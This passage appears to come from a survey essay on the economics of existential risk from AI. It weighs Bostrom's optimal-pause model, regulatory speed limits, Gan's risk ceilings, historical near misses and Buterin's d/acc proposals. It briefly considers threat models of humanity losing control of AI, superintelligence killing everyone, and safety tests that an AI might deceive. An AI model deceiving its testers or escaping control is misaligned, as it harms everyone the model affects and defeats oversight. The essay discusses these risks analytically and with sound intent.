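4. That is more than 40 years if *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

A person who wanted only to live as long as possible should thus accept a 96% chance of human extinction to get superintelligence rather than live without it. This result depends heavily on the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised average remaining life only from 40 to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, it would be 67%.

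### Fast development and a short pause

Nobody has to choose between today and never, so Bostrom next lets people wait while researchers make the AI safer. The trade-off is the one between state and transition risk, except that ordinary deaths, at 2.5% a year, now make up the state risk. If the danger starts at *p* and falls at a continuous rate *r*, the best delay in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

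Here *m*₀ is today's death rate of 1/40 a year and *m*₁ is the later rate of 1/1,400. If the formula gives zero or less, people should launch at once. The table applies the formula to several starting risks and rates of safety progress.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
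| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are short when safety research works very quickly, because it is soon finished. Unless the starting risk is very high, they are also short when the research hardly works, because people would die waiting for little benefit. Waits are longest when research is slow but still worth waiting for.

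Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. People who care less about distant years gain less from a 1,400-year life, so they should generally wait longer. But if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, the same impatience is a reason to launch sooner. People who dislike gambling with their lives should wait somewhat longer. If the death rate doubled around the time AGI arrives, perhaps because weaker AI had spread new weapons, the best pause would be slightly shorter.

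The most important change for policy is to let the speed of safety research vary between periods. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, Bostrom expects a burst of progress lasting weeks or months, because researchers can test it directly and use it to help with their work. He expects progress to stay fast for perhaps another year, then slow as they run out of easier problems.

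A month of delay therefore adds the most safety just after AGI becomes available and before anyone deploys it widely. In many of the cases Bostrom considers, people should pause at that point for a few months or a few years. It can even be worth hurrying through the earlier period to reach that point sooner. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case where AGI would normally take five years, the best plan is to launch it after 1.3 years.

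He also considers tests for deciding when to end the pause. In this version people don't know how dangerous the new AI is, and its starting risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. They run another test each time research has cut the risk by a fifth, and the AI fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. They should launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. But even if the AI can't deceive its testers, such tests distinguish poorly between a 10% risk and a 20% risk.

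Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early, people might think it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. It might also push development into secret military projects, or let computing power build up, making progress explosive once the pause ended. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up some of its lead over its rivals, because such a pause ends by itself when they catch up. He estimates that this lead is currently a few months at most.

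### Objections to Bostrom's premises

Critics first challenged the premise that only existing people count, arguing that existing people care about what happens after they die. Parents want their children and grandchildren to have a future, and many people without children would hate to see humanity end. A calculation of expected years of life leaves out these wishes, and one critic compared it to planning an operation without asking what the patient wants.

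Bostrom answered that he does not hold this view of ethics all things considered. He thinks it deserves some weight among others, and that philosophers can learn from working out what each implies. He also argued that it resembles how governments behave, since they spend far more on today's citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. He says in the paper that the effects of love within families may roughly cancel out, because old people would accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake and young people would accept a faster launch for their grandparents' sake.

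This is a fair defence of studying the question, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A government that cares much more about living citizens than about future ones may still care a lot about avoiding extinction, and grandparents who want their grandchildren to live longer may also want great-grandchildren.

Another objection is that people may be able to live much longer without superintelligence. Biologists might learn to slow ageing without it, or technicians might preserve people's brains until later doctors could revive them. Bostrom agrees that progress on either would be a reason to wait, but he thinks medicine has made slow progress against ageing and that very few people have signed up for preservation. He tests a case in which the annual risk of death before superintelligence is launched falls to 1 in 1,400. The best pauses become longer, but not dramatically longer if people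 discount the future at 3% a year. His critics reasonably wanted to know how likely such a breakthrough is, but he doesn't give an estimate.

The calculation also uses an average, which can hide who gains and who loses. Bostrom notes that *x* could stand for the share of humanity that dies instead of the chance that everyone does. A plan that was certain to kill 96% of people and give the other 4% another 1,400 years each would then pass his test. Most people would call that mass murder. A gamble in which everyone faces the same odds is different, but the risks of AI may not fall equally on everyone.

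Finally, some critics pointed out that death is not the worst possible outcome. A few people might use a superintelligence to enslave the rest, with no prospect of escape. If such a future is worse than death, a 1% chance of it should count for more than a 1% chance of extinction, and the 97% limit would be lower.

Bostrom argues that a society which gives priority to the worst off should launch superintelligence sooner, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He says the best launch date would be much later if people who reach about seventy have had a full life and gain little from more years. But he thinks people believe this mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year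 in exchange for excellent health.

### Going slowly in order to learn

In Bostrom's model, people wait mainly so that researchers can make the AI safer. Waiting can also show people how dangerous a technology is, which would be useful even if nobody could make it safer. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study this in "Regulating Transformative Technologies" (2024). In their model, a new technology raises productivity but may turn out to cause a disaster. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that the technology is safe, so the best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and then faster. They also find that if the damage would be large and would grow with the technology's productivity, it may be best to adopt a technology more slowly when it improves faster.

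Their argument depends on whether people can undo the harm. Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of bringing benefits worth 10 a year and a 20% chance of doing harm worth 30 a year. The expected gain is 2 a year. After one year, everyone will learn whether the technology is beneficial or harmful, even if they haven't used it.

- If people can switch it off, adopting it now is worth 2 in the first year plus an average of 8 in each of the next nineteen, a total of 154. Waiting a year is worth 152, so they should adopt it now.
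- If they can't switch it off, adopting it now is worth 2 a year for twenty years, a total of 40. Waiting is still worth 152, so they should wait.

Extinction is the clearest case of irreversible harm. But the example also assumes that people learn the truth just by waiting. With many technologies, people learn little until someone uses them or builds a larger version.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a company that learns both from scaling up a technology and from the passing of time. In each period, the company decides how far to scale up, and it can't reverse any increase. A regulator wants to prevent harm to society but knows no more than the company does, and perhaps much less. The company is more willing to gamble than the regulator, either because other people suffer much of the harm or because it would collect an unusually large share of the gains.

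Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator can do best, in the worst case, with an adaptive speed limit. This is a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period, and the regulator revises it as new information arrives. The proof is complicated, but the idea is fairly simple:

1. The regulator works out how fast she would go if she controlled the technology herself, and sets the cap there.
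2. In the worst case, the company knows nothing that she doesn't. No other policy could then do better than her own best plan.
3. If the company knows more, it may choose to go slower than the cap because it fears bad news. Since it is more willing to gamble than society is, a step that looks too risky to the company would also be too risky for society. The regulator therefore loses nothing by letting it hold back.

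They also show that when the technology has a finite number of levels, this is the only such policy the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. The result holds if people use the extra time to reduce the danger as well as to learn about it.

The theorem gives the form of a good rule but not a safe speed. It also leaves out two of the main worries about AI. The company in the model does badly if the technology is harmful, so it has some reason to be careful, whereas a real company might profit from a technology that hurts everyone else. The model also has only one company and one regulator, so it omits the risk that a foreign rival might take the lead because of the cap.

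### Can a regulator limit both danger and delay?

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether a regulator can guarantee both that the danger from AI never exceeds a fixed amount per month and that development never falls more than a year behind its full-speed schedule. A year is roughly how long a rival country would need to catch up. Several people have proposed limits of this kind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that slowing AI could provide a year or two for safety work.

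Gan's example covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms the best human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. About three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, when the AI is most capable. The ceiling on the hazard is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies.

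Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is:

1. Without protection, the final AI would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times.
2. In the basic case, each halving takes 2.9 months if the companies devote all their computing power to safety. The whole task takes at least 17.2 months.
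3. The regulator has 30 months, which is 18 at full speed plus the permitted year of delay.
4. If safety research were less than 17.2/30, or 57%, as productive as in the basic case, nobody could keep both promises.

In practice the companies also need computing power to develop the AI. Gan therefore considers a plan in which they spend the first year on safety research alone and then follow the original development path a year late. Their computing power quadruples during that year, so development needs only an eighth of it instead of half. If they put the rest into safety research, the regulator can keep both promises as long as research is at least 69% as productive as in the basic case. If research is between 57% and 69% as productive, Gan can't say whether another plan would work.

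At 69% productivity, this plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% for full speed in the basic case. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. They receive nothing for the first 30 months, so over two years they lose all the value, but AI improves so much in the example that most of the five-year value comes later. If the regulator could be sure that research was at least as productive as in the basic case, another plan would leave the same 8% risk and customers would lose only 4.1%.

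These figures are all estimates, not measurements. Gan takes the 75% and most of the other main inputs from the AI Futures Project's own judgements, and he says his results are what those judgements imply. He also derives the productivity of safety research from the project's forecasters, who thought that stricter regulation could reduce the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats that regulation as a one-year pause at the start, and calculates that a month of research must then remove 8.3% of all later danger. If the forecasters overestimated the effect of regulation, the 8.3% is too high. Lowering the 75% would reduce the risks he reports but leave the 57% and 69% thresholds unchanged, because he would lower the ceiling in proportion.

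Gan and Bostrom both want a pause, but they disagree about when. In Gan's basic case, the best time is at the start, when the AI is still fairly harmless and any new safety knowledge can protect every later version. By month 16 of full-speed development, waiting another month would increase the total risk, because the AI already in use would be so dangerous. Bostrom treats the launch as the dangerous moment, so keeping a finished AGI in the laboratory does little harm beyond the deaths from ordinary causes that occur during the wait.

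A later pause can be better in Gan's model too. If research productivity triples as AI improves, and half of what researchers learned early on stops being useful, the best time to start the pause moves to about month nine. But pausing then cuts the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, only slightly more than the 45 from pausing immediately. Bostrom's advice to hurry first is therefore risky unless researchers can learn much more from the finished system than from its predecessors, and can study it without letting it do harm.

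### The assumptions that decide the answer

Small changes in whose lives count can alter Bostrom's advice on when to launch. Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year. People who want only to live as long as possible should launch after about nine years, at a risk of 19%. If they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, they could wait almost twenty years under the same formula, and the risk at launch would fall to about 6%. Bostrom's earlier work on the value of the distant future implies that someone who cared equally about everyone who might ever live would wait far longer.

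Bostrom's result, like Jones's, depends on how fast utility flattens. Bostrom assumes, following studies of health, that extra years lose value only slowly. On that assumption, and without discounting, doubling a person's remaining life makes it 67% more valuable, and the 97% limit on acceptable risk falls only to 93%. But the same assumption implies that a person should accept a 40% chance of dying today for a 60% chance of doubling their remaining years, which many people would surely refuse. If doubling a life made it only 7% more valuable, the limit would be 30%.

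In both Bostrom's model and Gan's, delay has little benefit if safety research achieves nothing. Gan studies a rule that slows development by reserving most computing power for customers and safety research. If the research were useless, this rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people would spend longer with each dangerous AI. If research is as productive as he assumes, a year's pause with extra safety research at the start would cut that chance from 75% to 15%. Someone who expected the research to be useless and the risk to be very high should want to stop AI altogether, since slowing it down would not help.

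How people should learn about a technology depends most on whether they can undo mistakes. If so, they can often learn fastest by using it; otherwise they need to test or wait first. Evidence about particular AI systems can help settle whether mistakes are reversible and how productive safety research is, but not how much people should care about future generations or whether a very long life is worth risking the one they have.

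## The historical record of survival, disasters and near misses

Jones, Bostrom, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner all had to assume a figure for how dangerous the world already is. Historical evidence can replace a few of these guesses with measurements. This evidence is strongest for natural disasters, because people have always faced them.

### How rare natural extinction must be

Nobody can count past extinctions of *Homo sapiens*, since there have been none. Adding up the known hazards, such as asteroids and volcanoes, could miss one that nobody has thought of. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, avoided both problems by starting from how long people have survived:

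1. Suppose that all natural hazards together carry a constant yearly chance of extinction, μ. The chance of surviving *t* years is then e^(−μ*t*).
2. Fossils show that anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years.
3. If μ were 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower.
4. If μ were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten. The true risk is probably lower than this too, but with much less certainty.
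5. The genus *Homo* is about two million years old. Applying the one-in-ten standard to that longer period gives a limit of 1 in 870,000.

These are upper limits, and the true risk could be far below them. The last one, 1 in 870,000, is based on the survival of the whole genus, although several of its species died out. But fossils suggest that a typical early human species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correction for gaps in the fossil record, so the figure is also reasonable for a single species.

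The rates of known natural hazards are also consistent with the limits of 1 in 87,000 and 1 in 870,000 on the annual risk of human extinction. Asteroids at least five kilometres wide hit the Earth about once every six million years, and mass extinctions have happened about once every 30 million. By one estimate, very large volcanic eruptions happen about once every 17,000 years, which would exceed both limits if each eruption killed everyone. But communities in South Africa thrived through the worst eruption of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago.

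If the natural risk of extinction is at most 1 in 870,000 a year, technology that removed every natural danger could reduce that risk by at most about 0.01 percentage points per century. If a new technology carried a one-off 1% chance of causing extinction, offsetting it would take about 8,700 years of complete protection from natural dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, which is 870 times this upper limit on natural risk.

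Protection from natural hazards is therefore a good reason to develop advanced technology only if the technology adds almost no risk of its own, or if one looks very far ahead. An annual natural risk of 1 in 870,000 would add up to a 68% chance of extinction over a million years. David Deutsch's claim that a static society will eventually fail could therefore still hold, but natural hazards are not a reason to develop technology quickly.

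The method covers only dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk over human history, and some natural dangers may have grown. Modern travel can spread a disease that would once have died out in one valley, and a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that modern conditions would need to have multiplied the danger from natural disease at least 14 times, and perhaps 870 times, for its extinction risk to exceed 1 in 1,000 a year.

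The method also covers only extinction, while existential risk includes a collapse from which people never recover. Hunter-gatherers had no civilisation to lose, and people have farmed for only about 10,000 years. By the same one-in-ten standard, that shorter record only rules out a natural risk to farming societies of more than about 1 in 4,300 a year. A technology that fed people through a volcanic winter could therefore reduce existential risk by much more than the limit on extinction suggests, if such a winter might otherwise cause a permanent collapse.

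### Longer lives and fewer deaths from disasters

Techno-optimists usually point instead to global life expectancy, which rose from 32 years in 1900 to 73 in 2023, according to Our World in Data's *Life expectancy*. It more than doubled in every region, and people of all ages lived longer, so fewer child deaths explain only part of the increase. UN figures compiled in StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World* (2026) put global life expectancy at about 73.8 years in 2026.

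UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026) reports that the death rate of children under five has fallen by 60% since 1990, but 4.9 million still died in 2024. The rate fell by 3.9% a year between 2000 and 2015 but has fallen by only 1.5% a year since. A child in the country with the highest rate is 57 times as likely to die before the age of five as a child in the country with the lowest. On current trends, UNICEF expects another 27.3 million children under five to die before 2030, and 17.4 million of them would live if every country had the average death rates of rich ones. Much of the remaining gain would therefore come from spreading existing medicine, which is a reason to want economic growth in poor countries but not necessarily faster invention.

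Deaths from natural disasters have fallen even more steeply. The international disaster database EM-DAT records an average of roughly half a million deaths a year in the 1920s and 1930s, mostly from droughts and floods, and well under 100,000 a year since 2000, although the world's population has roughly quadrupled. Bangladesh shows how this happened. The Bhola cyclone of 1970 killed at least 300,000 people there. In 2007, after the country had built shelters and a warning system, Cyclone Sidr killed about 4,000.

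Famines that killed more than a million people happened in almost every decade from the 1870s to the 1970s and have been rare since. The worst, in China around 1960, killed tens of millions and lowered global life expectancy by about 3.8 years between 1958 and 1960. China's government caused the famine with its policies during a campaign to industrialise quickly, so it is hard to count it as a natural danger that progress had yet to remove.

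The covid pandemic caused the other steep drop in life expectancy since 1950. Global deaths were 6.2% higher than expected in 2020 and 17.9% higher in 2021, according to WHO's *World health statistics 2026*. In *Life expectancy is returning to pre-pandemic levels*, Human Progress, a website that promotes optimism about progress, quotes UN estimates that life expectancy had returned to its 2019 level by 2022 and passed it in 2023. But WHO says that the lost gains have not fully returned.

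These figures are good evidence that technology and wealth protect people from ordinary dangers, but poor evidence about existential risk. Life expectancy for 2023 is the number of years a newborn would live on average if the death rates of 2023 continued for life, so a catastrophe that might have happened that year but didn't has no effect on it.

Suppose everyone would otherwise live to exactly 73, but civilisation faces a 1% chance of extinction each year. Published life expectancy would stay at 73 until the catastrophe came, although the true expectation would be about 52 years. That is still far better than the 32 years expected in 1900, so a person born today could be much better off than one born then, even if humanity had an expected future of only a century. At a risk of 0.1% a year, a newborn would lose less than three years of expected life, a loss hardly anyone would notice.

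### Nuclear close calls

People who think technology has made the world more dangerous point largely to wars that nearly happened. In *Which Future?*, the physicist Nielsen (2026) writes that at least twice a single person chose to stop a full-scale nuclear exchange, and names Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov.

In October 1962, American destroyers were hunting Soviet submarines near Cuba, where the Soviet Union had been installing nuclear missiles. On 27 October they found B-59 and dropped small practice charges to make it surface. The United States had told Moscow that it would use this signal, but Soviet submarine officers later said the message never reached them. B-59 had been out of contact with Moscow for days, it was very hot inside, and its batteries were nearly flat. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, the captain thought that war might have begun and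 ordered his men to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, helped to calm him, and B-59 surfaced. Other veterans dispute parts of this account, including how close the captain came to firing.

Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983, when its computers reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines. Petrov expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed no missiles. He told his superiors that the alarm was false.

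Nielsen's description is probably too strong for Petrov, who had no power to launch anything. If he had reported a real attack, his superiors could also have seen that radar had found no missiles, and the country's leaders would still have had to order a launch. Nobody knows what those leaders would have done, and tensions were high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. On B-59, the judgement of a few exhausted officers may have been the only remaining safeguard, so the Cuban incident is better evidence that the system was fragile. Even there, one nuclear torpedo at sea might not have led to a general war.

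A near miss can therefore support either side. If an alarm fails but three further checks would have caught the mistake, the safeguards are working roughly as intended, whereas luck prevented the disaster if the last check was an officer who happened to be on board. Historians can often find out which safeguard failed first, but rarely how many others would have held. They also depend on what governments release and what participants remember in old age, so nobody has a complete list of close calls from which to calculate a rate.

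### Accidents in testing and research

No safeguard worked in the Castle Bravo test, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, so it wasn't a near miss in this sense. Neutrons turned lithium-7, which the designers had discounted, into tritium, a powerful fusion fuel. The extra nine megatons alone were about 600 times the Hiroshima explosion, and only the amount of material in the bomb limited the error. More than a thousand people were seriously exposed to fallout, according to Nielsen, and the number of deaths is still disputed.

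Some of the best physicists in the world made this mistake, with plenty of money and no wish to hurt anyone, so it is a fair warning about any argument that a new technology is safe because experts have calculated that it is. It doesn't show how often such calculations are badly wrong, since few people remember the tests that went as planned.

Biologists have had accidents of their own:

| Accident | What failed | What stopped it |
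|---|---|---|
| Influenza, first reported in China and the Soviet Union, 1977 | Researchers apparently released an old strain, through a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial | Nobody stopped it, but many older people were already immune |
| Smallpox, Birmingham, 1978 | Virus from a university laboratory infected a photographer who worked upstairs, and she died; investigators disagreed about the route | Doctors vaccinated and isolated her contacts, and only her mother also caught it |
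| Anthrax, Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Workers at a Soviet military plant apparently left out an air filter, and at least 66 people died | Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person |
| SARS, Beijing, 2004 | Researchers caught a virus that the laboratory had not inactivated properly | Officials traced and isolated hundreds of contacts; nine people fell ill and one died |

The evidence for a human cause of the 1977 influenza pandemic is mainly genetic. Influenza viruses change a little every year as they pass between people. The 1977 strain was almost identical to strains from around 1950, and its type had disappeared from people in 1957, so it had very probably been kept in a freezer. In 2015 the biosecurity researchers Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall argued that a vaccine trial was a likelier source than a laboratory escape. Either way, scientists seem to have restarted a pandemic. The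 virus mostly infected people under about 26, who were too young to have been exposed to it before.

In Birmingham and Beijing, people contained the outbreaks with methods that would probably work again. In the 1977 pandemic and at Sverdlovsk, the death toll depended mostly on which microbe had escaped. A pathogen that nobody was immune to and that spread easily before causing symptoms would have been much harder to stop.

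None of these accidents came close to causing extinction. The 2025 paper *Extinction of the human species* points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in all the places where people live, and leave the few survivors unable to support themselves or have children. The accidents are evidence that people make serious mistakes with dangerous technology, but they can't be used to measure how often such a mistake would become an existential catastrophe, because none has.

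### How much eighty years without nuclear war can prove

About 80 years have passed since nuclear weapons were last used in war, but this is weaker evidence that deterrence works than it may seem. If the risk of nuclear war were 1% a year, the chance of getting through 80 years without one would be 0.99^80, or about 45%, even though that rate would probably bring a war within the next century. The same calculation for other rates gives these figures.

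| Risk of nuclear war per year | Chance of 80 years without one | Chance of one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 39% |
| 1% | 45% | 63% |
| 2% | 20% | 87% |
| 3% | 9% | 95% |

The record is weak evidence for the lower rates. Someone who first thought annual rates of 0.1% and 1% were equally likely should now favour 0.1% by about two to one. For natural extinction, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used a one-in-ten standard, which rules out rates that would give humanity less than a one-in-ten chance of surviving as long as it has. By that standard, 80 years of survival rule out only rates above about 2.9% a year. The limit is this high because 80 years is 25,000 times shorter than the two million years of the genus *Homo*.

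The number of close calls is informative only if we know how dangerous each one was. Suppose there were ten serious ones. If each had a 5% chance of leading to war, the chance of surviving all ten was 60%. If each had a 20% chance, it was 11%. The absence of war therefore favours the 5% estimate over the 20% estimate by more than five to one, so a long list of near misses without a war is partly evidence that the safeguards were better than they looked. But even 5% per incident would be alarming if such incidents continued at the same rate.

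A nuclear war would also not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite President Kennedy's view that the odds of war during the Cuban crisis were between one in three and even. They calculate that if only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk in 1962 was more than 250 times their upper limit of 1 in 870,000 for the annual risk from natural causes. This result is very uncertain, because Kennedy's odds were an impression and the one in a thousand is an assumption. But even if both figures were several times too high, the man-made risk that year would still be larger than the natural one.

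### Do survivors see a biased record?

People can only study a history that humanity has survived. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued that this makes people underestimate the risk of very deadly events. In their example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it.

Imagine 1,000 planets in that position. 500 have no eruption, and the other 500 have one, which people survive on 50 planets. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which only 50, or 9%, have had an eruption. People who took 9% as the risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows with the deadliness of the event, and if an eruption always killed everyone, no inhabited planet would ever have had one. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that people should have no confidence in estimates based on history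 of the risk of events certain to cause extinction. If they are right, this seriously weakens the argument from humanity's long survival.

The philosopher Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. In the example, the risk is known to be 50% and the question is what survivors will see, whereas real people see the record and want to know the risk. For them, survival is itself evidence of lower risk, because dangerous planets seldom have survivors.

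Suppose that half of all planets are violent, with a 50% chance of an eruption every million years, and half are quieter, with a chance of one in eleven. After eleven million years, people on some planets look back and find exactly one eruption. Survivors on a violent planet would typically see a record like that, as Ćirković and colleagues say, but so few violent planets have survivors that about 72 quiet planets have this record for every violent one. A person who finds one eruption in eleven million years should therefore believe the risk is about one in eleven per million years, just as if there were no selection.

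Thomas also imagines Jill, who lives on Mars and would have survived if the Earth had been destroyed. She can surely estimate the risk of eruptions from the Earth's history in the ordinary way. Jack lives on the Earth and knows the same history, and Thomas sees no reason why he should reach a different answer merely because he is Jack.

The argument has one disputed step. Some philosophers think that if an event affects how many people ever live, that should change how likely people think the event was. Thomas replies that ordinary reasoning about chance is more secure than any theory of what people should believe if they did not know who or where they were. This seems sensible, since otherwise people would have to settle such theories before estimating the bias of a coin.

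Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had tried to correct for the bias. They supposed that, after humans evolve, some further step, such as the invention of language or science, has to happen before anyone can study the past. If that step happens by chance at a constant rate, the correction is less than a factor of two, however unlikely the step. This is because, on a very dangerous planet, the few who got that far would have done so early. If extinction typically came after 1,000 years, observers would usually find about 1,000 years of history behind them, rather than the 200,000 years that we find.

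The evidence disappears only if observers need an almost fixed time of nearly 200,000 years to develop. The paper calls this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. Thomas thinks even the paper's small correction is a mistake, because it treats the existence of observers as given when it is part of the evidence for a low risk. The two views differ little in practice for natural extinction.

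Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, estimated the risk of cosmic catastrophe from the Earth's age instead of its survival. If cosmic events often destroyed whole regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before the destruction reached them. The Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang, so they concluded that such events happen less than once in a billion years. This would reassure someone who distrusts the record of survival, but the argument applies only to natural events on a cosmic scale.

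*Nuclear Fine-Tuning*, a student paper on the EA Forum, argues that the record since the first atomic test is also misleading about nuclear war. But even by the formula of Ćirković and colleagues, selection can't make the record understate that risk by much, because a nuclear war would probably leave many people alive to record it. If humanity had a 90% chance of surviving one, the true risk would be at most 11% higher than the estimate from the record. That difference is small compared with the existing uncertainty, since the record is consistent with yearly risks from 0.1% to almost 3%.

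## Studies of whether technology favours attack or defence

Eighty years without nuclear war provide little evidence about weapons that don't exist yet, but researchers can study whether a technology is more useful for causing harm or for preventing it. The answer matters most to writers who want neither a race nor a halt and propose developing protective technologies first.

### Protection first

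Bostrom proposed differential technological development in his 2002 article *Existential Risks*. He thought nobody could permanently prevent a technology with large commercial value, but governments and funders could change the order in which technologies arrive. In biology, this meant promoting vaccines, drugs, protective equipment and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

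The order in which technologies arrive affects the total risk, even if all of them are eventually developed. Suppose, for illustration, that a weapon arrives in 2035 and a defence against it in 2045, and that each year in between carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. The total risk is about 10%. If extra funding brings the defence forward to 2039, the risk falls to about 4%.

In 2022 the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned the idea into advice for governments and research funders in *Differential technology development*. They recommend delaying risky technologies and advancing three kinds of helpful ones. Safety technologies make a risky technology itself less dangerous. Defensive technologies limit the harm it does, as a vaccine limits the harm from an engineered virus. Substitutes provide the same benefit at less risk, as solar panels do when they replace coal.

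### Buterin's version

Vitalik Buterin drew on that paper in *My techno-optimism* (2023), which Fortune (2023) described as a 10,000-word response to Marc Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin agrees with Andreessen that delaying technology does great harm. But he thinks the direction of technological progress matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone won't lead it in the right direction. He argues that the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and that solar panels improved because people worried about the climate and paid for the research.

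Those are good examples of people steering technology. But the damage in both cases built up over decades, which gave people far more time to respond than a fast pandemic would.

Buterin sorts defensive technologies into four fields. Two of them, cyber defence and information defence, differ in how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is.

| Field | Typical threat | Some of his examples |
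|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical | War or the collapse of supply chains | Missile defence, satellite internet, ways to live without long supply chains |
| Biological | Pandemics | Air filters, ultraviolet lamps, wastewater monitoring, rapid tests, vaccines |
| Cyber | Hacking and theft, where the attacker is usually obvious | Security chips in phones, hardened operating systems, cryptography |
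| Information | Falsehoods, where people may disagree about who is lying | Community Notes, prediction markets |

He thinks people underrate resilient infrastructure most of all, because he expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains rather than from blast and radiation. Community Notes attaches corrections to posts on X. It favours corrections that users across the political spectrum approve of, so neither side alone can decide what counts as true.

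Buterin also wants defences that don't depend on a powerful authority. He thinks Switzerland's mountains helped it stay free and decentralised by making it hard to invade. Where attack is easy, he expects frightened people to accept a strong protector, who may then stay in power permanently. In a sequel, *d/acc* (2025), he rejects the constant surveillance that Bostrom imagined using to stop lone attackers, partly because the people at the centre can be the source of the danger.

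Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, praised Buterin's essay but noted that it did not specify how markets would have to change. Safety is often a public good, which markets undersupply. If one tenant pays for an air filter in a shared hallway, the others breathe cleaner air for free, so each tenant has a reason to wait for someone else to pay.

Companies can sell some defences at a profit. When it interviewed Buterin, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours advertised a programme that pays founders' living expenses for 12 weeks in exchange for an option to invest $250,000 in each company. For projects that can't make money, Buterin proposes a system in which jurors compare the value of two projects at a time and AI models extend their judgements to the rest. This could distribute donations better, but it still relies on people donating.

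### Why AI is an exception for Buterin

Buterin thinks AI is unlike the printing press or the aeroplane because it may become a new kind of mind that surpasses ours. He thinks a superintelligent AI could kill everyone, whereas he expects parts of civilisation to survive a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. He also fears AI that obeys its owners, because dictators have always depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse an order, and an army of robots would remove that check.

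The criticism he found most convincing was that he had no plan for a superintelligence that arrived within about six years, before people had built the defences. In the 2025 sequel he therefore added two fallback measures:

- **Liability.** People who use AI, offer it as a service or develop it would have to pay for the harm it causes. Buterin would consider extending this to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over while causing a catastrophe, which would give a power company, for example, a strong reason to secure its computers.
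- **A hardware pause.** If liability proved too weak, governments could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would run only if three international bodies all signed an approval each week. The same signatures would cover every chip, so it would be hard to exempt an army.

He calls both measures stopgaps, since whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. The hardware pause is also hard to reconcile with his dislike of central control, because any one of the three bodies could halt most of the world's advanced AI by refusing to sign. In the pause's defence, he notes that it would treat all countries equally and would not affect consumers' computers.

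### Why attackers may gain first and defenders later

d/acc works best if defenders can eventually get ahead and stay there. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, studied what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more, in the same proportion. They found that in some conflicts the extra investment helps attackers at first and defenders later.

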